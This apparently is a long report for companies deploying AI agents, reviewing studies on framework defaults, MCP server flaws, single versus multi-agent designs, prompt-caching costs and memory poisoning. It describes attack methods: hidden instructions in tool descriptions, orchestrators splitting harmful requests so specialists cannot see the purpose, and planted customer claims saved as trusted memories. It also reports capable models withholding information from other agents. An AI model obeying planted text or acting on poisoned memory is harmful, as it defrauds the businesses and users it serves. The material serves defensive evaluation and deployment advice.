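The three defaults alone were also not enough for the attack, which worked only when the agents' tools could run without supervision. AppOmni does not say whether that was the initial setting for the two agents it used. ServiceNow also has a property that forces an agent to run all its tools autonomously if any one of them does, but it is off unless an administrator turns it on.

A company could have tickets categorised more safely by putting the agent that does it in a separate team from the agent that can edit records, since categorising a ticket doesn't require the second agent's help. The company would lose some of the convenience of agents that find each other, which AppOmni describes as one of the features that make Now Assist unique. ServiceNow grouped agents automatically, so every customer that published agents to one assistant started with the same default grouping.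 This is better evidence of a shared weakness than one company's careless configuration would be.

### How developers pick a framework

If deployers compared frameworks on security, suppliers would have a reason to ship stricter defaults. The largest study of how developers choose frameworks suggests that other concerns dominate. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,575 agent projects on GitHub and thousands of developer discussions, and reports that more than 80% of developers struggle to work out which framework suits their needs.

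Wang and colleagues compared ten frameworks on five criteria: how quickly developers can build with a framework, how well it simplifies complex behaviour, how hard it is to learn, how efficiently it runs and how easy it is to maintain. The researchers meant these criteria to reflect what developers need, and security is not among them. But the researchers chose the criteria themselves, so the omission doesn't prove that developers ignore security.

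Wang and colleagues' results show why a framework that is attractive at the start can be hard to maintain later. LangChain and AutoGen, a framework for conversations among agents, were the best for rapid prototyping but also the most complex to maintain. LangChain and CrewAI were the easiest for beginners. Version conflicts affected more than 23% of projects. A team that expects an upgrade to break its agent has a reason to postpone the upgrade, and may then miss a stricter default or a security fix. The researchers did not test whether this happens.

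The rankings draw on a narrow sample. About half of the 11,910 discussions behind them concern LangChain, and only 224 concern CrewAI. The projects are public GitHub repositories with at least a small following, so they include experiments and hobby work. The data end in July 2025. The rankings reflect what developers discuss when they build in public, which may differ from what a bank's purchasing team would ask.

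### Weaknesses in MCP software

MCP is popular because it lets almost any agent connect to almost any tool. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, argue that this breadth makes it less secure. Of the 275 rules they counted in the specification, only 59 (21.5%) are always compulsory, 78 are compulsory in certain circumstances, and 138 are recommendations or options. Developers of the official software kits can therefore leave out much of the protocol without breaking its rules, and each kit leaves out different parts.

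For example, MCP recommends that a server notify the agent's software when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript kit sends this notice, but Yang, Bai and Lu found that the Python kit did not. A malicious server built with the Python kit could therefore add hidden instructions to a tool's description, and the model would read them without anyone receiving a warning. An attacker who controls the server could withhold the notice with either kit, so the TypeScript kit's default offers limited protection against this attack. A deployer would do better to save the descriptions a person has approved and block any tool whose description later differs.

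An automated analysis of ten official kits found 1,270 missing rules and marked 1,265 of them as potential security risks. The risk label excluded almost none of the missing rules, and about 14% of the 1,270 were false alarms, so the total is best read as a list of possible problems to check. Yang, Bai and Lu sent 26 randomly chosen reports to the maintainers, who acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority.

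Servers have a different problem, because MCP gives outsiders' text a route to sensitive operations. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) traced how data moves through 15,452 public server repositories. In some, text from a request could reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command, and in others, untrusted material could return to the model in a tool's output. The study's software flagged 549 groups of suspicious paths in 424 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

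Those 87 servers are about 0.6% of the total, a smaller share than the alarm about MCP might lead one to expect. But the study looked for only one family of faults, excluding malicious servers and most authentication failures, and it doesn't show how many companies use each server. An average over thousands of repositories is also little help to a deployer who needs to know whether the particular server behind a refund tool is sound.

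### From an open default to an insecure deployment

Deployers can make a framework's default settings stricter or looser, so the evidence doesn't show that open defaults necessarily produce insecure agents.

Many teams don't use a framework, including most of those that Pan and colleagues interviewed. A team that writes its own code avoids a supplier's permissive defaults, but it also loses the supplier's step limits and has to build any approval step itself.

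Deployers who use a framework can undo a restrictive default, sometimes by accident. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent repositories for loops that could keep calling models or tools with no effective limit, and confirmed 68 endless-loop faults in 47 projects by manual review. Popular frameworks supply such limits, but developers had omitted them, set them badly or applied them to the wrong part of the program. In one project, the code that called the model would keep looping as long as the model kept requesting web searches.

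That is only 0.7% of the repositories, so the study also gives some support to the opposite view, that protective defaults mostly hold. The evidence is inconclusive because the method finds only loops visible in the code, and the researchers did not compare frameworks with and without a default limit.

Settings can also fail to do what a careful deployer expects. In a forum post, *Response API - MCP Tool - require_approval filter issue*, a developer described giving OpenAI's interface an empty list of tools to exempt from approval. The developer expected every tool to need approval, but none did. One LangChain component, *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, rejects any step limit below 25, such as a cautious limit of ten, and falls back to another value because a lower limit "would break otherwise-valid runs".

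The design of agent software varies widely. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, compared 70 public projects and found that moderate isolation was common, but auditing strong enough for high-risk work was rare. More capable projects did not reliably have more mature controls, so buyers can't assume that a product with many features also has mature controls.

None of these studies recorded how many live deployments keep each default, so they can't support a firm conclusion. The closest evidence on frameworks is Chen and colleagues' comparison of the OpenAI Agents SDK with OpenClaw, but the two differ in much more than their defaults.

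It is reasonable to expect many deployers to keep a default that connects agents or grants access without showing them. This inference is strongest for hosted platforms such as ServiceNow's. A developer using a framework has to write down which tools an agent gets, but an administrator who publishes two agents to the same assistant may never learn that one can now call on the other.

### Settings to check before launch

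- List every tool and set its approval rule explicitly, even if the default is already right. As a baseline, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) lets agents read on their own, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter rules for payments, deletions and outgoing messages. Trigger each rule in a test to confirm that the agent really stops.
- Find out which agents can call on which others. Separate any agent that reads outsiders' text from agents that can change records or send messages, unless the task needs both.
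- Check whose permissions the agent uses. If it acts with those of the person who started the conversation, repeat the test as an administrator, because that is when planted text can do the most damage.
- Look at what carries over from one conversation to the next. CrewAI lets developers keep a tool's confidential results out of later turns, and warns that the application itself must control who can open a saved session.
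- Run generated code in a sandbox, and confirm which folders and network addresses it can reach.
- Replace credentials meant for development. Microsoft's sample signs in with a credential that is convenient for testing, but Microsoft recommends a specific one for production, partly because the fallback methods can create security risks.
- Import only the tools you need from each MCP server, require authentication wherever the server handles private data, and save the approved tool descriptions so that you can detect changes. Importing fewer tools is also cheaper and faster, according to OpenAI.
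- Set limits on steps, running time and spending, then make a test agent exceed each one. Check that the limit also covers retries and any agents it calls.
- Fix the version of the framework and read the release notes before upgrading. OpenAI, for example, changed how much conversation history one agent passes to the next in version 0.6.0 and changed it again in 0.7.0. Repeat these tests after every upgrade, even if your own code is the same.

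## Choosing one agent or several

The usual argument for using several agents is that they can reach better answers by splitting up a task, debating it or checking one another's work. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that researchers at Stanford argue most of this apparent advantage comes from the extra computing power a team uses, with some important exceptions. If a company tests one agent against a team of four, the team may do better mainly because it uses more computing power.

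### When a team does better

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with groups of agents. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget constant and changed only the model and the arrangement of agents. They first tested 180 combinations on four sets of tasks. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers 260 combinations on six sets.

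The study tested a single agent and four multi-agent systems. One was a star, and another was a mesh in which three agents debate. In the third, three agents work independently, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. The fourth was a hybrid, a star whose agents can also message one another.

| Task set | One agent's success rate | Change with a star | Change with independent agents |
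|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |

The changes are relative, so the star's gain in financial analysis means it succeeded on 63.1% of tasks instead of 34.9%. The mesh did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all teams and tasks was a loss of 0.3%, but that average doesn't predict the result for any particular job.

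The logs help explain the spread. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. In the team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

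A refund at the online shop suits a single agent because each step depends on the one before. The agent has to find the order before it can check the policy, and check the policy before it can issue the refund. Comparing six possible kettle suppliers would suit a team much better, because the agents could research them separately.

The most reliable predictor of whether more agents would help was a single agent's success rate. Once that reached about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve results, and this rule was right in 94% of the checks on bug fixing and command-line work. Kim and colleagues now call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", and their results include exceptions. The mesh did better than a single agent that already completed 62.9% of office tasks, while the star did worse than one that completed only 34.4% of command-line tasks.

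A second finding, that teams do particularly badly on tasks with many tools, is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks.

### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues put coordination overhead at 58% for independent agents, 263% for a mesh, 285% for a star and 515% for the hybrid. They present these figures as token costs, but the percentages exactly match the increase in turns per task, which rose from 7.2 for one agent to 27.7 for a star. Their separate measure of success per token implies a smaller difference, with a single agent achieving 3.1 times as many successes per token as a star. Since the two succeeded about equally often on average, a star probably costs between three and four times as much to run as a single agent.

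Token prices vary widely between models, so this estimate of the shop's bill assumes an average of $3 per million tokens. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 cases a month and a single agent uses 20,000 tokens on each. The single agent then costs $600 a month, and a star costs roughly $1,900 to $2,300. If each unfinished case costs $5 in staff time, the star has to finish between 250 and 340 more cases a month than the single agent to pay for itself, or about three more in every hundred.

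On the office tasks, which are the closest of the six sets to the shop's work, the star finished slightly fewer, so the shop would pay more for both tokens and staff. The mesh finished 3.5 more in every hundred, which would save $1,750 in wages for an extra $1,100 to $1,600 in tokens. A slightly more expensive model could eliminate that small profit. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the mesh would clearly save money, but the star would still lose money because it finishes fewer tasks.

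Cost therefore favours a single agent, but only weakly. A company has no commercial reason to build a team of agents unless the team finishes more work than one agent would. When it does, the wages saved soon exceed the extra spending on tokens. This is consistent with how most of the groups interviewed by Pan and colleagues viewed their running costs in 2025.

A company can cut the cost of a team of agents by giving some roles to a cheaper model. Kim and colleagues tested this on web research. In star teams, where agents communicate through a central one, those that mixed stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than those built only from the stronger model. Mixed mesh teams, where agents communicate directly with each other, scored two points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in them.

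### Mistakes that spread between agents

Kim and colleagues estimated from the logs that error amplification was 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for a star. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, but the number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and a single agent on 46.6%.

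Amplification alone also did not predict performance. The journal version keeps a narrower result, that amplification lowers performance more on tasks a single agent already does well.

Nobody checks an independent agent's work, so its mistakes go straight into the final answer. In a star, the orchestrator can compare results before combining them. A single agent left out facts it had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and a star reduced this to 8.3%. Coordination also caused new failures, such as two agents misunderstanding each other, but these were rare in a star (1.8%) and common only in the hybrid (12.4%).

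For honest mistakes like these, a deployer could reasonably conclude that a star is the careful choice. The results are different when the person giving the instructions means harm.

### A malicious user and a team of specialists

Hagag and colleagues tested 13 arrangements of agents in three environments: a web browser, a desktop computer and a coding sandbox. In each, they used an existing set of harmful requests with the same wording and scoring, and changed only the arrangement. The attacker was a user who simply asked for something harmful. The table shows results for their main model, GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI. An "executor" carries out whatever the orchestrator asks, while each specialist has only some of the tools.

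| Arrangement | Browser: harmful tasks completed | Browser: ordinary tasks completed | Coding: harmful tasks completed | Coding: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60% |
| The same, reporting back after every action | 3% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42% |
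| Star, four specialists | 31% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54% |

Splitting the browser work between two specialists nearly quadrupled the number of harmful tasks completed. The success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 92.9% to 95.2%, which is one more success out of 42. A company that tested only ordinary tasks would have seen this slight improvement and missed the increase in harmful tasks completed.

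In coding, two specialists did worse on both ordinary success and harm, so a deployer would have little reason to choose them. An orchestrator whose executor reports back after every action would be more tempting, because it raised ordinary success from 58% to 70%, but it also raised harmful completions from 9.4% to 25%. In the browser, the same design had the lowest rate of harm of any design.

The safety ranking of the topologies also changed with the type of task. The star was the riskiest for browsing and the safest of the three for coding, where the chain was by far the worst. The mesh was the safest for browsing but completed only 34 of the 42 ordinary tasks, a shortfall that disappeared when its agents shared memory. On the desktop, all three topologies completed more harmful tasks than one agent did, but the numbers are small (two of 44 for one agent, seven for the chain). GPT-4o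 also failed almost every ordinary desktop task, so the desktop results don't show how much ordinary work a safer design would fail to complete.

The star design, which has a central orchestrator, contained unintentional errors best in Kim and colleagues' study, but in the browser it was the worst choice against a malicious user. An orchestrator that checks whether an answer is correct doesn't necessarily check whether the request should have been made, so good reliability results aren't evidence that a team of agents is secure.

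### How splitting a task hides its purpose

Suppose a thief who has got into a customer's account asks the shop's agent to change the email address, buy a gift card with the saved payment card and send it to the new address. A single agent reads the whole request and may recognise that the account has been stolen. In a star, a central agent splits the request, so the accounts agent is asked only to update an email address and the sales agent only to sell a gift card. Both tasks are routine, so neither agent has any reason to refuse.

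Hagag and colleagues think this is what happened in their tests. Their orchestrator split a harmful browser task into steps such as opening a page, filling in a field and clicking a button, and gave each step to a different specialist agent, so none of the specialists could see the whole task.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator saw the original request. A single agent refused 75% of the harmful browser tasks at the planning stage. An orchestrator with one executor refused 90% or more in two of the three versions tested, while an orchestrator with two specialists refused only 40%. The purpose was equally visible each time, so something about dividing work among specialists made the model less likely to object. Hagag and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap" in which the orchestrator splits up tasks without judging whether they are safe, but they did not test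 why this happens with specialists and not with a single executor.

If the cause is partly how the orchestrator understands its job, changing its instructions might help. Later work by the same group, *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), supports this. Adding a security warning to the system prompts of a star running Qwen3-235B, an open model, cut harmful completions from 36% to 7%. The attacks were not adapted to the warning, so this result probably overstates its effect, but adding a warning costs almost nothing.

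The other topologies fit the same explanation. In the browser mesh, where each agent could see the full goal, the agents refused 78% of harmful tasks during planning. In the coding chain, one agent designed the program, the next wrote it, and two more reviewed and tested it. These agents refused only 8.1% of harmful tasks during planning. By the time a request for malicious software reached the agent writing the code, it looked like a normal specification from another agent.

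Engineers sometimes withhold context from agents because doing so improves their work. In *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski (2026) reports advice from Clement Pang, who has been building an open-source system for running many agents. Pang found that review agents that had never seen the discussion behind a piece of code regularly spotted options the original agent had missed. The same isolation could stop a reviewer from noticing that the code is part of something harmful. One remedy is to use two reviewers, one that sees only the code and one that also sees the original request, but this costs more.

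### Stronger models and untested attacks

Models with better safety training mostly resisted these attacks. In the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of harmful tasks in any arrangement, and Claude Sonnet 4 no more than 7%. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks. The completion rate of the open model Qwen3-VL rose from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists, and that of Llama 70B rose from 27% to 42%. On the desktop, however, simple delegation made even strong models more vulnerable.

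*ORBIT*, a toolkit for testing the security of multi-agent systems that appeared in September 2026, repeats the browser comparison with newer models.

| Model | One agent | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 5% | 3% |

With 100 harmful tasks in each test, only Qwen's rise from 17% to 36% is clearly more than chance. In a mesh, GPT-5.4 completed all 42 ordinary tasks and Qwen completed 44 of 45, so the mesh's earlier poor record on such tasks may have been specific to GPT-4o. These results help confirm the earlier findings for newer models, but they are not an independent replication, because the same researchers used the same harmful tasks.

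A larger gap is that neither study tested indirect prompt injection against different topologies. For a shop that has to accept emails from strangers, the choice between one agent and several probably matters most for this type of attack. *ORBIT* comes close, because it can hide instructions in a tool's output and includes ready-made arrangements of agents for airline customer service, including one that separates agents that can read records from agents that can change them. But the published experiments left out customer service.

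### When separation contains a breach

The cheapest design for the shop is a single agent with all the access, but a successful prompt injection would then expose everything. Several agents could be safer if the shop divides the access among them as well as the work.

For example, a reading agent with no other tools could turn each email into an order number and a reason from a fixed list, such as "damaged" or "late". A second agent would look up the order and decide on the refund without seeing the email. An instruction hidden in the email could make the first agent choose the wrong reason, but its text could not reach the second agent.

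The less that can pass between the two agents, the stronger the protection. If the reading agent writes a free-form summary, the hidden instruction may survive in it, and the refund agent would receive the instruction from an agent it works with. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which hostile content passes through uncompromised specialist agents to a powerful tool, and warn that summaries can omit where a request came from. The harm depends on what each agent the instruction can reach has permission to do. At ServiceNow, the agent that read tickets had little power of its own, but it could call on another that could edit records, so separating them gave no protection.

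Yang and colleagues also point out that interaction between agents does not always make a system less secure, and that the same arrangement may raise or lower the risk depending on the models and roles. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Hagag and colleagues gave their specialists different tools, but their attacker wanted the whole team to complete a harmful task. Dividing the tools can't stop that when the orchestrator may use all of them. Their results show the risk of misuse by users, but they don't show whether separation limits the damage from a hidden instruction.

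Separation can make agents less effective. *ORBIT* tests one design in which a model without tools reads all untrusted material and passes a summary to a second model that can act. On software bugs, this cut the share of issues resolved by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries left out useful detail. *ORBIT* does not test the design against indirect injection, the attack it is meant to defend against.

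A company can often get some of the same protection with one agent by limiting what the lookup and refund tools can do. Ordinary software enforces these limits without using extra tokens. A second agent is worth considering when one task needs text from strangers, private data and the power to act, and limiting the tools can't remove any of the three.

### Do better models favour simpler designs?

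If teams of agents stop helping once a single agent is good enough, each new generation of models should make more teams unnecessary. Companies would switch to single agents to save money, and the switch would also make one agent responsible for the whole request.

Some evidence suggests that using several agents adds little or makes results worse. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on web research, a single agent scored 45% and the best team 48%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better, either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, which tested eight models instructed to maximise the group's revenue, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from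 the others even though sharing it had no downside for them.

But a high score on general tests doesn't guarantee that a single agent will do well on a particular job. Gemini 3.0 Pro has the same overall score as GPT-5.2 on the index that Kim and colleagues use, yet alone it completed only 36% of the web research tasks, and the best team raised that to 50%. Deployers therefore have to test a single agent on the work they want it to do. Companies also give better models harder jobs. An agent that handles refunds easily may next have to negotiate with suppliers. Its success rate there could fall below 45% again, and a team could again be worth paying for.

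Companies may also keep a design after the reasons for it have gone. Marshall reports that 47% of respondents to VentureBeat's October 2026 survey said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 36% needed more than a month of extra engineering, and only 13% found the swap almost effortless. A company that has spent a month fitting a new model into a team of five agents is unlikely to ask right away whether one agent would now be enough, though this is an inference, since the survey did not cover the number of agents.

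The security problem is likely to be worst among deployers that choose cheap models. Deployers have more reason to try a team when a model often fails alone, and both the open models and the older GPT-4o became much more dangerous in these tests when the researchers split the work among several agents. But less capable models aren't always more vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 has one of the lowest general scores among the models Kim and colleagues used, yet it resisted Hagag and colleagues' attacks well. The model's safety training protects a team, and buyers can't judge that training by comparing price and ability.

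A deployer can check this before committing to a team by running the same harmful requests through the single agent and the proposed team, using the model it intends to deploy, and counting how many each completes. Hagag and colleagues' 100 browser tasks were enough to distinguish a completion rate of 10% from one of 38%, but they would not reliably distinguish 5% from 10%.

### How common large teams were in late 2026

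Large teams of agents existed by late 2026, but there is little sign that they were typical. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, describes one of the largest, at DBS Bank, where chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos and people are responsible for the final analysis. The example comes from a Google Cloud announcement, and Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

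Other reports suggest that the big teams were outliers. To introduce the event where Pang spoke, Wroblewski cited a remark by the computer scientist Alan Kay about living in the future if you are willing to pay for it. In *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) found that Adobe, Salesforce and two other large companies were getting better returns from fewer, more targeted deployments. This finding is about how many jobs a company gives to agents rather than how many agents share a job, but it does not suggest a rush towards large teams. The surveys of deployers don't show how large the teams are. KPMG's figures for multi-agent systems, for example, count a system with two agents the same as one with eighty.

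Research gives some reason to expect large teams to stay rare, at least where the agents talk to one another. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, and that ten agents need about 157 turns per task, 22 times as many as one agent. They also found that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents.

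DBS Bank's chains may escape that problem, because each agent in a chain only has to deal with its neighbours. Kim and colleagues did not test chains, and the longest that Hagag and colleagues tested had four agents. In a chain of 70 or more, an agent near the end could be dozens of steps away from the borrower's own documents, working from earlier agents' interpretations of them. If one of those documents contains a false figure or a hidden instruction, the bank relies on the person who reviews the memo to check the original.

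## Choosing what agents remember and share

A false figure or hidden instruction usually does damage within only one task, but if an agent saves it, it can come back in every later task. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything an agent seems to remember is text that ordinary software saved and put back into the model's input. The deployer decides what text to save, how long to keep it and who else can read it.

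| Where the text is kept | Example from the online shop | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Working context of one task | The email, the order record and the agent's steps so far | Looking up the order again at each step |
| Memory kept between sessions | A note that the customer has already sent photos of the cracked kettle | The customer's effort, and the tokens needed to reread old emails |
| Memory shared between agents | The returns agent's finding that the kettle qualifies for a refund | A second check by the refunds agent |
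| Store shared between customers | A note that this kettle often cracks in transit | Diagnosing the same fault for each customer, and engineering time spent on separate stores |

Some of these savings remove a safeguard. If the refunds agent relies on the returns agent's note, nobody checks the claim a second time. Yang and colleagues point out in their review of multi-agent security that shared memory can also bring back an attacker's influence after the original exchange has ended. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that undoing the damage is much harder with several agents than with one.

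### What prompt caching saves

The working context can be expensive because the software sends it again with every call. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, each starting with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and refund policy. At full price, the shop pays for 200,000 input tokens. With prompt caching, a typical provider charges 1.25 times the normal price to store the opening on the first call and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it on the other nine:

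(20,000 × 1.25) + (9 × 20,000 × 0.1) = 25,000 + 18,000 = 43,000

The opening now costs as much as 43,000 ordinary tokens, a saving of 78.5%. OpenAI gives the same ratio, 2.15 to 10, in its caching guide. This calculation leaves out the model's output and any text after the opening.

Reusing cached text cost even less with some models in late 2026. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists reuse at a twentieth of the normal price for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which lowers the total to the equivalent of 34,000 full-price tokens, and at a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2, which lowers it to 29,500. OpenAI also charges a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Sol. At the $2 per million input tokens listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, caching cuts the cost of the opening from 40 cents to just under 7.

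Agents can share a cache without getting each other's data. The cache holds intermediate results from the model's calculations, and the provider reuses them only for a request that begins with exactly the same text. An agent could not use it to discover a customer's address, because its request would already have to contain that address. Neither company shares caches between organisations. OpenAI warns of one narrow leak, in which a user submits guesses and watches for cache hits to learn whether matching text was already cached. Giving each customer a separate cache key helps prevent this, but the shop then pays to store the same opening text once per customer.

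The shop can therefore keep its customers' conversations apart and still get the discount, as long as each conversation starts with the same instructions and the customer's details come later. Separate agents are more likely to lose the discount because they usually have different instructions and tools. Two agents that make five calls each, with different 20,000-token openings, cost 66,000, compared with 43,000 for the single agent. But specialists often need shorter instructions. If each opening is 10,000 tokens long, the total drops to 33,000, less than for the single agent.

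A deployer could also recover the discount by giving every agent the same list of tools, but then the agent that reads strangers' emails would have the refund tool. OpenAI offers a safer way to do this, a setting that restricts which tools an agent may call without changing the list.

Timing also affects the cost. If ten agents start at the same time, none of them has stored the opening yet for the others to reuse, so together they could cost 250,000, more than without caching. By default, Anthropic keeps an opening for five minutes after its last use. If the agent waits longer than that for a member of staff, the shop has to store the opening again, which brings the total to 66,000. If the shop instead paid twice the normal price to keep the opening for an hour, the total would be 58,000.

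These differences come to a few cents per task at Sol's prices, and Datadog's records suggest that many deployers pass up even the larger savings. Caching is therefore at most a weak reason to merge agents' contexts when keeping them separate would be safer.

### How planted text becomes a trusted memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to save false or malicious text that will influence its later work. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might forward all future invoices, long after the email has left its context.

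At the shop, a customer could begin the attack by asking a harmless question about delivery and adding that the shop has agreed to refund this account without asking for returns. The agent answers the question and saves the claim, because its instructions tell it to save useful facts about customers. A month later, the customer reports that an expensive coffee machine arrived broken. The software finds the note and puts it in the model's input alongside the shop's real records. Nothing in the note shows that the claim came from the customer, so the agent treats it as one of those records and pays the refund.

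Agents save text in several ways. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four:

- The text tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything relevant, as at the shop.
- The agent summarises a long conversation to make room, and the planted text survives in the summary. Attackers can repeat a claim to make it look important.
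- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure. This can do the most damage, because the agent later follows the procedure step by step.

The attacker can also split the text into pieces that look harmless. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one message says that a company has two systems for releasing software, another says that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address, which belongs to the attacker. Checking each message separately finds nothing wrong, but when the agent recalls all three, it sends the company's software to that address.

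### How often poisoning works

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested each stage separately. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles and code, and measured how often six models saved the intended false memory. With its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of those meant to change how it talked to the user and 91.5% of those meant to change its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, so the surrounding software also made a difference.

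A separate model that selects relevant memories retrieved the planted one for 94% to 98% of related agent tasks, but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once it was retrieved for a related task, the agents acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. Claude had the lowest rate. It rarely saved these instructions but usually followed one that was already in its memory. A deployer therefore can't count on a model that rarely saves such instructions to ignore one that got into its memory some other way.

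Dash and colleagues show that memory design affects how often an agent saves planted text and later acts on it. They ran two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes, on the same model with their default memory settings. Hermes saved the planted text in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. In a later session, Hermes acted on 65% of what it had saved and OpenClaw on 17%. Hermes has looser rules for saving and loads its saved notes at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a note only when the agent searches its memory.

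The table shows how often attacks succeeded from start to finish. The figures for Dash and colleagues combine their two stages and average across the types of attack.

| Test | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | Agent saved the text and acted on it in a later session | About 5% |
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | The same | About 43% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, related agent tasks | The same | 3% to 66%, depending on the model |
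| Pulipaka and colleagues, unrelated agent tasks | The same | 0% to 5% |
| *MemoryDojo*, ordinary planted text | Agent carried out the attack in at least one later session | 15% to 46%, depending on the memory system |
| *MemoryDojo*, text refined for each memory system | The same | 30% to 71% |
| *MemoryDojo*, memory already holding about 50 ordinary conversations | The same, with tasks from several fields | 0% to 45% |
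| Gao and colleagues, no defences | Response matched the attacker's aim | 55% to 67%, depending on the model |

The tests count success differently, so their rates can't be used to rank the products. In *MemoryDojo*, for example, an agent with many later sessions has many chances to fail. With 50 earlier conversations in memory, the most easily poisoned system carried out the attack in 45% of runs but in only about 5% of later tasks. Existing memories competed with the planted one for retrieval, so tests that start with an empty memory probably overstate the danger to an agent that has been working for months.

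Some of the highest figures also come from favourable conditions. Pulipaka and colleagues planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on the public versions of both ChatGPT and Claude, but they had chosen attacks that had already worked in their experiments. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, which used only ordinary queries, achieved its reported success rates largely in idealised settings. Those rates were over 95% for planting text and over 70% on most datasets for changing behaviour.

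The tests may also understate the danger because Dash and colleagues excluded memory that several users share. For the shop, shared memory could be the most attractive target, since one customer's false note might affect how the agent treats everyone else.

### When agents share memory

Hagag and colleagues' comparison of agent teams, in which the attacker was a malicious user, also tested what happens when agents can see each other's work. These are GPT-4o's results with each agent's memory private and with the full history shared:

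| Team | Harmful tasks completed: private memory | Harmful tasks completed: shared memory | Ordinary tasks completed: private memory | Ordinary tasks completed: shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31% | 33% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| Browser, mesh | 7% | 8% | 81.0% | 97.6% |
| Coding, star | 17.5% | 23.8% | 48% | 38% |
| Coding, mesh | 20.6% | 15.0% | 54% | 62% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
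| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |

The evidence for sharing is strongest in the browser mesh, which completed 41 of the 42 ordinary tasks with shared memory and 34 without it, while harmful completions rose by only one in a hundred. In coding, shared memory made the star worse on both measures and the mesh better. Hagag and colleagues suggest that seeing one another's code may have helped the mesh's agents spot harmful work. But chance could explain any of the changes in harmful completions, and the mesh's increase on the desktop was two tasks out of 44.

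Other models gained less from sharing memory in the browser mesh. Claude Sonnet 4's success on ordinary tasks rose from 95.2% to 100%, while GPT-5.4 already completed every task without shared memory. On the desktop, sharing cut GPT-5.4's success on ordinary tasks from 28% to 4% in a mesh and from 22% to 6% in a star. Sharing could also do more harm in models with weaker safety training. In the browser star, Llama 70B's harmful completions rose from 35% to 45%.

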